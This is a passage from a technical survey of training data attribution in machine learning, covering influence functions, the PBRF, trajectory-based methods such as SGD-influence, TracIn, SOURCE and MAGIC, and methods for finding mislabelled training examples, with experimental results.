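When the loss is half the squared error, this is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. For the usual classification loss, it amounts to training on the network's earlier probabilities instead of the recorded labels. In both cases it is never negative, and it is zero when the output hasn't changed.

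The first term therefore keeps the network's predictions where they are, including its mistakes. The second raises the loss on z, which undoes the effect of training on z. The third, the damping penalty, keeps the weights near θˢ. Without the second term, the minimum would be at θˢ however early training stopped, so any movement away from θˢ comes from removing z and none of it from further training.

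In the regression where training stopped at a slope of 1.5, the PBRF without damping gives a slope of 1.538 for removing (1, 1), and the influence function gives 1.536. Both are close to 1.5, whereas retraining ends at 1.692.

Bae and colleagues trained five networks on a tenth of MNIST and compared the influence function's predictions of test loss with the results of three procedures. The Spearman correlation with retraining from the original starting weights was at most 0.12 for every network. The correlation with retraining from the trained weights ranged from −0.51 for VGG13 to 0.58 for AlexNet. The correlation with the PBRF was 0.99 for the MLP and AlexNet, 0.77 for VGG13, 0.76 for ResNet-20 and 0.52 for LeNet.

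Results from a simpler procedure support this explanation. Bae and colleagues continued training twice from the same weights, once with the example and once without it, and took the difference, which cancels much of the effect of longer training. For MLPs on four datasets, influence estimates had correlations of 0.52 to 0.75 with this difference. Their correlations were −0.14 to 0.57 with ordinary warm-start retraining and 0.71 to 0.88 with the PBRF.

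Bae and colleagues removed random examples, most of which probably have little effect, while Basu and colleagues removed the ones with the largest estimated influence. This may be one reason why correlations with retraining are near zero in the first study and often moderate in the second. An influence function could still find the few examples with large effects even if its correlation with retraining is near zero for random examples.

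### Is the PBRF enough?

The PBRF describes how a trained network would change if one example's influence were removed and the network otherwise stayed as it was. Leave-one-out retraining produces a different network, which may have settled in another minimum. The PBRF is arguably better for understanding a model already in use, because it leaves out changes unrelated to the example. It is less useful to someone who plans to delete data and retrain, because they need to know how the new network will behave. Bae and colleagues' correlations show that influence functions predicted this badly.

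Bae and colleagues claim that the PBRF can replace leave-one-out retraining for identifying influential or mislabelled examples. For influential examples, this is true only if "influential" means having a large PBRF effect. They didn't remove the examples with the largest PBRF effects and retrain from scratch to see whether the output on a query changed.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" tested whether self-influence can identify wrong labels, though only on an MLP. The experiment used a tenth of MNIST, with random labels on 10% of the examples, and ranked all the examples by self-influence, once using the PBRF and once using the influence function. Checking the top 20% of the PBRF ranking uncovered over 80% of the wrong labels, and the influence function did similarly well. Checking 20% of the examples at random would uncover about 20%.

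This is good performance, but the only baseline was random checking, and ranking by training loss would have been harder to beat. The label errors were also uniformly random. The test supports the conclusion that self-influence can expose wrong labels even when influence functions predict retraining poorly, but it doesn't show that computing self-influence is worth the effort.

### Why influence fades with further training

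Schioppa and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions behind influence functions that are doubtful for modern networks. These concern convexity, numerical stability, the path of training and the divergence of the weights after a change in the data. Schioppa and colleagues argue that most of them can be dealt with, but that divergence limits the method. The longer training continues after an example is removed, the less the influence function predicts about the result, even if training involves no randomness.

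A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Take two copies of a network that train on the same minibatches in the same order, except that one of them never sees example z. After z's first appearance their weights differ slightly. In each later step, this difference is multiplied by roughly

1 − learning rate × curvature

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, each step multiplies the difference between the two copies by 0.9, so it soon vanishes. With a curvature of −0.1, the factor is 1.01, and the difference grows about 21,000-fold in 1,000 steps. Long before then, the copies reach regions with different gradients, and a straight-line estimate from the original weights no longer describes the gap between them. In logistic regression with L2 regularisation, the curvature is positive in every direction, so the copies end up close together and the estimate stays useful.

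Schioppa and colleagues showed that influence functions' predictions become less accurate as retraining continues, both for BERT, a pretrained language model, and for ResNet image networks. This happens even when retraining starts from the trained weights, so the warm-start gap can't fully explain it. A good correlation after a few hundred steps of retraining may not hold after a few thousand.

They then used influence functions to correct wrong predictions, which requires forecasting the effect of only a few training steps, too few for the weights to diverge much. When a model got a query wrong, they fine-tuned it for a few steps on influential training examples, and this corrected the prediction in both text and image tasks. But a step on an example whose gradient resembles the query's tends to lower the query's loss even if that example had nothing to do with the original mistake. The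 method is useful for repairing a model, but its success is weak evidence about what caused the error.

### What remained of the 2017 claim

Basu and colleagues reproduced Koh and Liang's result for a convolutional network in a similar test on MNIST. The Pearson correlation was 0.95 for the query with the highest loss and 0.92 for the one with the median loss, both above the original 0.86. But without weight decay, the correlation for the highest-loss query dropped to 0.41, and for ResNet50 it was only 0.24 even with weight decay.

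By 2023, there was good evidence that influence functions approximate leave-one-out retraining for regularised linear models, and for the most influential examples in some small, regularised networks. For deeper networks, the best-supported interpretation was that influence functions estimate the PBRF, a local response of one trained network. Researchers who wanted to know how an example had affected the network over a whole training run turned to methods that follow the training path.

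## Following an example's effect through training, 2019–2026

The formula for an influence function has no term for when the network saw an example. Suppose two pictures each appear once in a training run, one in the first minibatch and one in the last, and both have the same gradient at the final weights. The influence function gives them the same score for every query, although thousands of later steps may have erased the first picture's effect. Reading the score as an estimate of the PBRF doesn't account for this timing either, because the PBRF also starts from the final weights.

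The problem is worse when training has several stages. A network might learn from photographs and sketches first and from paintings afterwards. To use an influence function, a researcher has to pool the two collections and assume that the final weights are at a minimum for both. But the network may have forgotten much of the first collection by the end of training, as *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* points out.

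### How an effect shrinks or grows

Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through the actual training steps. Suppose again that two runs differ only in that one leaves out example z, and let d be the weights of the run without z minus the weights of the run with it.

1. Until z first comes up, the runs are identical and d is zero.
2. When a minibatch of B examples contains z, only the normal run takes z's share of the step, which is −(learning rate / B) × g(z). This adds (learning rate / B) × g(z) to d.
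3. Once d is no longer zero, the two runs compute their gradients at different weights. If d is small, these gradients differ by about H × d, where H is the Hessian of the loss on the current minibatch. SGD subtracts the gradient times the learning rate, so d changes by −learning rate × H × d.

Together, these give a recursion:

new d = (I − learning rate × H) × old d + (learning rate / B) × g(z)

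Here I is the identity matrix, and the last term applies only in steps that use z. At the end of training, the dot product of d and the query's gradient estimates how much leaving out z would change the query's loss.

In a network with one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 4, each step multiplies the effect of an earlier change by 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. If z has a gradient of −2 and is alone in its minibatch, leaving it out changes the weight by −0.2 at first. Over the next five steps the difference shrinks to −0.12, −0.072, −0.043, −0.026 and −0.016, about 8% of its original size. Even if z came up every five steps with the same gradient, the total effect of leaving it out each time would never exceed 0.22 in size, because the effect of each omission nearly vanishes before the next. With a curvature of 0.1, each step preserves 99% of the effect, and repeated omissions could build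 it up to about −4.1.

### Retracing every step

Running the recursion forwards requires a separate d for every training example, each with one entry per weight. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara avoid this in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (2019) by starting from the query and working backwards. They call their measure SGD-influence.

1. During training, save the weights, the learning rate and the members of the minibatch at every step.
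2. After training, set a vector u to the query's gradient.
3. Go back one step. For each example z in that step's minibatch, add (learning rate / B) × u · g(z) to its score, using the weights saved at that step.
4. Replace u with u − learning rate × Hu, which takes one Hessian-vector product. Return to step 3 until the beginning of training.

One backward pass scores all the training examples for one query, but it needs a copy of the weights from every step. *Data Cleansing for Deep Neural Networks with Storage-efficient Approximation of Influence Functions* (Suzuki, Kobayashi and Narihira, 2021) measured the storage this takes for a small image network with 1.236 MB of weights. Twenty epochs on MNIST required 38.64 GB, and the last epoch alone required 1.932 GB. For a network with a billion four-byte weights, 10,000 steps would require 40 TB.

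Hara and colleagues tested the estimates on training sets of only 200 examples, so that they could leave out each example in turn and rerun SGD. They used logistic regression and a network with two layers of eight units. The table shows Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Data | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, influence function | Network, SGD-influence | Network, influence function |
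|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (tabular records) | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 20 Newsgroups (two topics) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| MNIST (1s and 7s) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

SGD-influence did better in every case, but its tau of 0.45 for a tiny network trained for ten epochs means that it put only 72.5% of pairs in the right order. The comparison also favours SGD-influence, because the reruns kept the same starting weights and minibatch order, as the recursion assumes. Hara and colleagues prove an error bound for losses that aren't bowl-shaped, but it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, even if longer runs use a smaller learning rate.

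They then used the scores to clean MNIST and CIFAR-10, removing the training pictures that appeared to raise the average loss on 10,000 validation pictures the most. With 100 pictures removed, the test error of a convolutional network fell in 25 of 30 repetitions on MNIST and 26 of 30 on CIFAR-10. Removing pictures chosen by two outlier detectors brought no significant improvement. One detector, an autoencoder, tended to choose pictures with noisy or vivid backgrounds, which look odd but apparently do little harm.

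Retracing only the last epoch worked about as well as retracing all twenty. But the main comparison favored the last-epoch method, because the retrained network saw the removed pictures for 19 epochs and went without them only in the last. Suzuki and colleagues simplified the method further by using the final weights for every step of the last epoch, and they report similar gains in accuracy from cleaning. Their version stores only one copy of the weights, but its scores contain almost no information about the path that training took.

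### Adding up gradient products

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a simpler method called TracIn. It starts from the case where every step uses one training example, so the change in the query's loss during that step can be credited to that example. The credits of all the examples add up exactly to the total change in the query's loss during training.

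For a small step, the fall in the query's loss is approximately the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. Pruthi and colleagues checked this on MNIST with a network of 240,000 weights and found a correlation of 0.978 between the approximate and actual changes per step. Storing every step is impractical for longer runs, so the practical version uses a handful of checkpoints:

TracIn score = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × g(z) · g(q)

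The method computes both gradients at the checkpoint's weights and needs no Hessian. A positive score means that training on z lowered the query's loss.

TracIn leaves out the factor (I − learning rate × H), which describes how later steps change an update's effect. In the example with one weight, an update has lost 92% of its effect after five steps, but TracIn still counts it in full. Pruthi and colleagues knew that Hara's method used a Hessian to follow an example through minibatches that don't contain it. They considered this less relevant to their problem because the exact version of TracIn would require knowing the query during training.

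A TracIn score therefore describes how the query's loss fell during training, which can differ from what would happen if the model were trained without z. This may be an advantage for duplicates. Two copies of a photograph each have a leave-one-out effect near zero, but TracIn can credit both for the loss reduction they produced. However, these scores are misleading for someone who wants to know what deleting one copy would do.

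The 0.978 correlation supports the method's accounting of loss changes during training, but it doesn't show that the scores predict the results of retraining. The main evaluation by Pruthi and colleagues, which used self-influence to find wrong labels, doesn't test this either.

### Dividing training into segments

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* presents SOURCE, a compromise that keeps the recursion without retracing every step. It divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient, the average Hessian and the learning rate as constant within each. It also averages over the random choice of minibatches, so it doesn't require a record of exactly when z was used.

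With constant curvature, the repeated multiplication has a simple formula. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction with curvature σ:

share of an earlier effect that survives the segment ≈ exp(−ηKσ)

effect that builds up during the segment ≈ (1 − exp(−ηKσ)) / σ × average gradient of z / n

Here n is the number of training examples. To find an example's final effect, SOURCE takes the effect that builds up in each segment of training, multiplies it by the share that survives each later segment, and adds up the results.

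Suppose a segment has K = 100 steps and a learning rate of η = 0.1. In a direction with a curvature of 4, almost none of the effect from earlier segments survives, and the multiplier on the gradient is 1/4, as in an influence function. In a direction with a curvature of 0.01, about 90% of an earlier effect survives, and the multiplier is 9.5, whereas the inverse Hessian would give 100. The influence function assumes that training has reached the minimum, but 100 steps are too few to get there in such a flat direction. With only one segment, SOURCE is close to an influence function with damping of 1/(ηK), which is 0.1 here.

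In the experiments, SOURCE used the EK-FAC approximation of curvature and six checkpoints grouped into three segments. This takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same approximation. Averaging the weights within each segment first reduces that to three times as much. EK-FAC never produces negative curvature, which keeps the calculation stable but also means that SOURCE can't represent effects that grow during later training.

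The paper compared SOURCE with TracIn, TRAK, EK-FAC influence functions and a method based on the similarity of internal representations. With checkpoints from a single run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on regression, image, text-classification and language-modelling tasks. When the researchers averaged each method's scores over ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10.

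SOURCE had a clearer advantage in settings where influence functions should do poorly. In one test, networks were trained for only three epochs on data with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In another, a network was trained first on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and the task was to predict how removing digits from the first stage would affect the final network. SOURCE did well here too, and its scores from a single run typically beat the other methods' scores averaged over ten runs.

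When the researchers removed only one training example, the LDS dropped sharply for every method, which they attributed to variation between runs. They also tested Hydra, a method that traces training but sets the Hessian to zero, and concluded that accurate curvature is important for good results. This is evidence that the part of the recursion TracIn leaves out matters.

### Differentiating through one fixed run

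*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) fixes the random seed, so the model's initial parameters and the order of the data never change. The query's loss then depends only on the weight given to each training example, and MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of the loss with respect to those weights.

For plain SGD, SGD-influence over a whole run is already this derivative. MAGIC also works with other optimisers, such as Adam, by treating their internal running averages as part of the state that each step passes on. To save storage, its REPLAY algorithm keeps only about log T states in memory for a run of T steps, but it takes about T + T log T training steps. In practice, one query takes three to five times as long as training the network. A query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on an A100 processor, so 2,000 queries would take about three weeks.

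An exact derivative can still poorly predict the effect of removing an example, because it describes an infinitesimal change in the example's weight. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore require training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the change in the output. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth and need adjusting. A simple workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then can't trace the effects of data used in those steps.

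When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, it reached 0.97 on fine-tuning data, while the other methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, whereas the scores from TRAK and EK-FAC were off by orders of magnitude. Its LDS fell as the researchers removed more data, up to 20%, because the straight-line extrapolation covered a longer distance.

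These figures aren't comparable with the results for SOURCE. The SOURCE experiments usually removed half of the data and averaged the measured outputs over 5 to 100 seeds, while MAGIC's tests removed much less and retrained with the original seed. TRAK and EK-FAC were designed to predict an average over seeds, so part of the gap between them and MAGIC comes from testing on a single seed. Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging MAGIC's scores over many seeds would predict that average too. With 20 seeds, this would take as much compute as 60 to 100 training runs per query.

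| Method | Saved from training | Main cost | Held fixed | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence | Weights at every step | One backward pass per query | Starting weights and data order | Not reported |
| TracIn | A few checkpoints | Gradients at each checkpoint | The path training took | Below SOURCE |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints | About six EK-FAC influence calculations | Starting weights, but not data order | Usually the highest in its tests, mostly with half the data removed |
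| MAGIC | About log T states in memory | Three to five training runs per query | Starting weights and data order | 0.96 and 0.97 with 1% removed |

### Where the errors come from

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, divided the errors of an efficient version of SGD-influence into three kinds: mismatches between the formula and the training procedure, inaccuracy in the first-order approximation, and small rounding differences. To measure the errors, they left one example out of a single training step, reran the remaining steps and compared the resulting change in loss with the estimate.

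The most important mismatch was the optimiser, because SGD-influence assumes SGD but most large models are trained with AdamW. AdamW gives each weight its own step size based on running averages of past gradients and their squares. Removing an example changes these averages as well as the weights, and the changes carry over into later steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the recursion that tracks the weights and both averages. It needs about three times as much computation and working memory. The table shows Spearman correlations between the estimated and measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

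| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.00001 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
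| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The AdamW formula is better in every row, but its estimates for the convolutional network at the higher learning rate are still nearly useless, even though the correlation rises sixfold. The formula evidently has to match the optimiser. When Deng and colleagues trained the fully connected network with SGD instead, at a learning rate of 0.001, the SGD formula reached a correlation of 0.707 and the AdamW formula only 0.047.

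After this correction, nearly all the remaining error in the fully connected network came from the first-order estimate of how the weights change. A higher learning rate makes each step's error larger, and errors accumulate over more steps in a longer run. Near the end of training, the estimates ranked the examples within a minibatch almost perfectly, even at the highest of the three learning rates tested.

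The best correlations come from low learning rates and runs far shorter than real training runs. The MNIST runs had only 78 steps. AdamW moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in each step, so at a learning rate of 0.00001 no weight could move by more than about 0.0008, and the network probably learned very little. For GPT-2 at a learning rate of 0.0001, doubling the number of text blocks, which raised the number of steps from 48 to 96, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327. At 0.00001 it fell only from 0.810 to 0.785.

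Deng and colleagues also give a formula that estimates the size of the error for each example without retraining. On the two MNIST networks, its ranking had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors, so it could help users decide which scores to distrust.

Another remedy, when choosing training data during a run, is to estimate an example's effect a few steps later instead of at the end. For the fully connected network, it worked best to look 5 steps ahead at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. In a fine-tuning test with Llama 3.2-1B, choosing half of each batch this way gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 1.89. Choosing with scores traced through a whole earlier run gave 1.96, and choosing with TracIn gave 2.15. Looking only a few steps ahead suits data selection, but it can't explain how an example from early in training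 affected the finished model.

### The sizes of the tested models

According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, no one had applied exact unrolling to a network with more than about 300,000 weights by 2024. The paper tested SOURCE on networks with 560,000 to 120 million weights, the largest being GPT-2.

The tests on models with a billion or more weights are narrower than the models' size suggests. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so the derivative involved far fewer than two billion trainable weights. Deng and colleagues checked their estimates for Llama 3.2-1B on a run of only 64 steps, shorter than the planned 100-step learning-rate warmup. They also computed scores using small random subsets of the weights and averaged them over ten subsets, which may account for some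 of the error. All of these language-model experiments started from pretrained models, so none followed an example's effect through pretraining.

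## Which signals find mislabelled examples best, 2020–2025

Predicting what a network would do without certain data may require following a whole training run, but finding wrong labels could take much less work. Any score that is usually higher for mislabelled examples can help find them, and recording the average loss over an ordinary training run takes almost no extra computation. Gradients and influence functions are worth computing only if they find considerably more errors than average loss does.

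### Planting errors and looking for them

Researchers usually test a score by changing some of the labels in a dataset they trust, as Koh and Liang did with spam emails. They then train a model on the altered data, rank the training examples by score and count how many of the changed labels are near the top. If 10% of the labels are wrong, checking 100 examples at random finds about 10 errors, so a useful score must have clearly more than 10 errors in its top 100.

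The share of changed labels affects how good a result looks. Suppose the top 20% of a ranking of 50,000 pictures contains 80% of the errors. If 10% of all labels are wrong, 4,000 of the top 10,000 pictures are mislabelled. If only 1% are wrong, 400 are, and a reviewer has to look at 25 pictures for every error found.

Randomly changed labels are easier to find than real mistakes. Real mistakes are often consistent, such as leopards labelled "tiger", so a model can learn them as if they were a rule. If most labels in a group are wrong, the correct ones look like the errors.

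### TracIn against influence functions

Pruthi and colleagues planted label errors more plausible than random ones. They trained a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with its original labels, then changed 10% of the labels, each to the wrong class that the network had scored highest for that picture. Training on the altered labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. Training accuracy reached 99.6%, so the network fitted nearly all the wrong labels.

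The pictures were ranked by three scores, which were self-influence computed with TracIn, self-influence computed with influence functions, and representer values. The representer method writes the last layer's weights as a weighted sum over the training examples and scores each example by the size of its coefficient. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, while the same share of the other two rankings contained less than 50%. Correcting the labels that TracIn found also improved test accuracy more. TracIn did best on MNIST too, where the network was small enough to use all its weights.

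On CIFAR-10, all three methods used only the last layer. There, the gradient is the prediction error multiplied by the features from the layer below, so apart from the bias weights, TracIn's self-influence is

sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (length of prediction error)² × (length of features)²

EL2N averages the length of the prediction error. In the earlier example with three classes, that length was about 0.37 when the network favoured the recorded class and 1.07 when it didn't. With equal features, this version of TracIn scores the second label about eight times as high at that checkpoint. It therefore largely measures how badly the network's predictions fitted the label at nine points in training.

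TracIn's use of checkpoints from throughout training probably explains much of its lead over influence functions, which use only the final weights. By the end of training, the network had fitted right and wrong labels alike, so those weights gave little basis for distinguishing them. Pruthi and colleagues also found that different checkpoints helped find different errors, with epoch 30 exposing more mislabelled deer and frogs and epoch 150 more trucks. Weighting the checkpoints equally worked about as well as weighting them by learning rate. But the comparison didn't include plain loss averaged over the same checkpoints, so it is stronger evidence for using several checkpoints than for using gradients.

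### Four choices behind most methods

George and colleagues point out that most detection methods differ in only four respects: the model they train, what they measure for each example, whether they repeat the measurement on other models or checkpoints, and how they combine the results. The table shows the last three for some well-known methods.

| Method | Measurement | Repeated over | Combined by |
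|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | Loss on the recorded label | – | – |
| Self-influence | Influence function | – | – |
| Forgetting events | Whether the answer matches the label | Training | Counting changes |
| Area under the margin | Margin | Training | Sum |
| TracIn | Gradient of the loss | Training | Sum |
| Variance of gradients | Effect of the input on the logit | Training | Variance |
| Confident learning | Probability of the recorded label | Models trained on different subsets | Average |

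Thinking of the methods this way makes it easy to swap one part for another, and it let George and colleagues apply methods designed for neural networks to other models. They had to adapt the variance of gradients for linear models, where changing the input has the same effect on the logit for every example. The variance is therefore identical for all examples and can't rank them, so they measured the effect on the predicted probability instead, which differs between examples. They also noticed that Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker's own toy experiment used a network equivalent to a linear model, so its reported result can't be right as described.

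### Nineteen datasets with two kinds of error

George and colleagues then compared the methods on ten text datasets and nine tabular ones, with about 1,900 to 200,000 examples each. They gave each dataset two sets of noisy labels.

In one set, every example had a 30% chance of getting a label drawn at random from all the classes. With two classes, half of these draws give the correct label, so about 15% of the labels end up wrong. The other set came from automatic labelling rules. A rule might mark every message that contains a web link as spam. The researchers labelled each example by a vote of the rules, broke ties at random, and dropped examples that no rule covered. The share of wrong labels ranged from 3% to 50%. In a dataset of YouTube texts, the rules mislabelled 4% of one class but 22% of the other. Like many human annotation errors, these rule-made errors depend on the content of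 the example.

The detectors used either a linear model or gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees built one after another. The main comparison included no neural networks. In one experiment, the researchers restored the true labels of the 10% of examples that each method ranked least trustworthy. In another, they removed the examples ranked least trustworthy. Both times, they trained a new model and measured its loss on the test set. The whole benchmark required training about three million models.

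On most datasets, restoring the labels that a detector flagged helped more than restoring the same number at random. The most consistent method was AGRA, which compares the gradient of an example with the average gradient of a minibatch that doesn't contain it. If the two point in different directions, the label is suspect. The modified variance of gradients was among the best methods when used with a linear model, and the area under the margin also gave promising results. Forgetting events didn't work well. George and colleagues suggest that they may not have found good settings for this method, or that boosted trees and linear models don't forget examples the way neural networks do.

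AGRA's success is some evidence for using gradients, but a weak reason to choose them over simpler scores. George and colleagues found no clear winner because the results of the different methods overlapped so much, and the best method varied by dataset. They tested plain loss but don't comment on its results specifically. Detectors found more errors on datasets where their underlying model classified more accurately, and linear models were usually better for detection than boosted trees.

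Errors from labelling rules were harder to deal with than random ones. A method's performance on random errors was also a poor predictor of its performance on rule-based errors, even for the same training examples. Most of the tests described so far used uniformly random errors, so their rankings of methods may not hold for real datasets.

### When removing examples helps

Models trained only on the correctly labelled examples consistently did better than models trained on everything, even though they had less data, so removal can work if the detector is good enough. In practice, removal reduced the test loss most of the time, but only when George and colleagues had correctly labelled validation data to choose the settings. The most important setting is the share of examples to remove. When they chose it using validation data with the same kinds of error as the training data, removing nothing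 usually appeared best, because a model that reproduces the errors also scores well on noisy validation labels.

This is a serious limitation, since someone with enough correct labels to tune a detector could also train on them. George and colleagues favour methods that train on both a small trusted set and a large untrusted one.

Removing suspected errors can also make a dataset less representative. Most detectors removed a larger share of the smaller classes, probably because rare examples and wrong labels are hard to learn for similar reasons. Filtering each class separately, which should prevent this, made no consistent difference to the test loss. Better ranking of the errors correlated only mildly with better models, presumably because losing a rare correct example can do more harm than keeping a wrong label.

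Methods for finding mislabelled examples can also flag correctly labelled ones, as a small demonstration on pictures shows. George and colleagues applied TracIn to CIFAR-10 using features from a pretrained network. The least trusted pictures included a windsurfer labelled "ship", a dog that looks like a cat and a close-up of the front of a truck. In a collection of animal photographs, the least trusted pictures included drawings of a cheetah and a wolf, and a coyote sitting in a bus. Only the windsurfer is clearly mislabelled. A person checking the flagged pictures would keep the truck and the coyote, but automatic removal would delete them. In Feldman and Zhang's experiments, pictures like these were sometimes the only ones that helped a network classify similar test pictures.

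Training on altered copies of each example is one way to separate rare examples from ambiguous ones. The added copies should make rare examples easier to learn, while ambiguous ones stay just as hard. This can't settle every case, because copying a mislabelled rare example also copies its wrong label.

### Which layers of a language model to use

Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, looked for wrong labels in the fine-tuning data of language models. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard benchmark of language tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Each task had up to 4,500 training examples, and they flipped 20% of the labels at random. They fine-tuned four models with LoRA: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B.

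Vitel and Chhabra scored each training example by how much training on it helps the model on 500 validation examples, unlike self-influence, which measures how much it helps the model on that same training example. In the simplest version, the score is the dot product of the gradients of the training and validation examples at one checkpoint. A mislabelled example's gradient should point against those of the validation examples, giving it a low score. They also tried cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the gradients, and DataInf, which approximately corrects for curvature. They computed the scores separately for different layers, removed the lowest-scoring 30% of the examples and retrained, with ten seeds per setting.

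Computing gradients for every layer of a large model is expensive, so it is useful to know which layers to choose. In *First is Better than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), Yeh, Taly and colleagues recommended the word embeddings, the first layer, which stores a list of numbers for each word or part of a word. Their argument concerned cancellation:

cancellation = sum of the lengths of the examples' gradients / length of the resulting change in the weights

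If two examples have gradients of 5 and −4.9 for a weight, the weight hardly moves. Its cancellation ratio, the sum of the gradients' absolute values divided by the absolute value of their sum, is 9.9/0.1, or 99. With gradients of 5 and 4.9, the ratio is 1. Yeh and colleagues argued that a weight with high cancellation has little effect on what the model learns but can still add large numbers to the influence scores, so it is better to leave it out of the calculation.

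Vitel and Chhabra confirmed that word embeddings have low cancellation, with averages of 2.2 to 3.5 in three of the models, compared with 4.0 to 17.7 for groups of attention layers. But some individual weights, including some in the embeddings, have extreme cancellation that can't be seen in a layer's average. Cancellation also had little or no relation to accuracy after filtering, with correlations between −0.3 and 0.3.

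They also prove that weights with high cancellation can help. Suppose a mislabelled example has a gradient of 5 for some weight and a correctly labelled one has −5. The two cancel completely, but a validation example with a gradient of −1 gives them scores of −5 and 5, which separates them perfectly. A detector needs some cancellation because wrong labels push weights in the opposite direction from right ones. The proof shows only that such cases exist, not that they are common. Yeh and colleagues had tested a different effect, the change in one query's prediction when the examples working against it are removed. The low correlations are therefore the stronger objection, at least for cleaning a whole dataset.

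When scores were averaged in the ordinary way, the best layers depended on the model. DataInf did best with layers 8–15 on Mistral, closely followed by layers 0–7. For Qwen, layers 7–13 were consistently good. For RoBERTa, DataInf worked best with the last six attention layers, but the plain dot product did best with the embeddings, as Yeh and colleagues would have predicted. The classification head, the final layer that produces the answer, was a poor choice for every model. On Mistral, accuracy differed by 10–15% between the best and worst layers.

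### Combining the scores

Averaging scores over validation examples and layers lets a few very large ones outweigh all the others. Vitel and Chhabra tried two alternatives. The first ranks the training examples separately for each validation example and layer, then adds up the ranks. For each validation example, the second gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next lowest and so on down to zero. It then removes the training examples with the most votes. Both methods ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong.

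Voting usually improved the results of DataInf and the dot product, but it made cosine similarity worse on Mistral. The table compares some of the results with those of an ideal filter, which removes every mislabelled example plus enough correctly labelled ones to reach 30%. It gives test accuracy in per cent, with the average in the last column.

| Model | Examples removed | QNLI | MRPC | SST-2 | QQP | CoLA | MNLI | RTE | STS-B | Average |
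|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DataInf, layers 0–7, averaging | 80.7 | 71.9 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 74.9 |
| Mistral | DataInf, layers 0–7, voting | 82.9 | 74.2 | 89.3 | 80.7 | 80.6 | 79.0 | 66.6 | 77.2 | 78.8 |
| Mistral | Ideal filter | 87.1 | 77.2 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 69.0 | 78.5 | 81.9 |
| Llama | Random 30% | 76.7 | 71.6 | 89.5 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 73.3 | 56.3 | 82.2 | 76.3 |
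| Llama | Cosine, layers 4–7, adding ranks | 77.5 | 70.2 | 91.3 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 80.9 | 76.0 |
| Llama | Ideal filter | 83.8 | 79.9 | 93.5 | 84.4 | 83.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 | 85.9 | 82.2 |

On Mistral, voting closed more than half of the gap between averaging and the ideal filter. On Llama, the highest-ranked influence method did no better overall than removing examples at random: it was better on four tasks and worse on four. Many mislabelled examples were at the top of Llama's influence ranking, where the most helpful examples should be, and the rest were mostly at the bottom. Removing only the lowest-scoring examples therefore leaves the mislabelled examples at the top in the training set.

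These accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because they come from the epoch with the best result on the test set. Vitel and Chhabra also compared filtering with removing random examples, not with keeping all the data, so a high ranking doesn't show that filtering is better than leaving the errors in.

### The Noise Detection Rate

Retraining to test every combination of layer and method takes a lot of computing. Vitel and Chhabra propose checking the Noise Detection Rate instead:

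Noise Detection Rate = mislabelled examples among the lowest-scoring k% / all mislabelled examples

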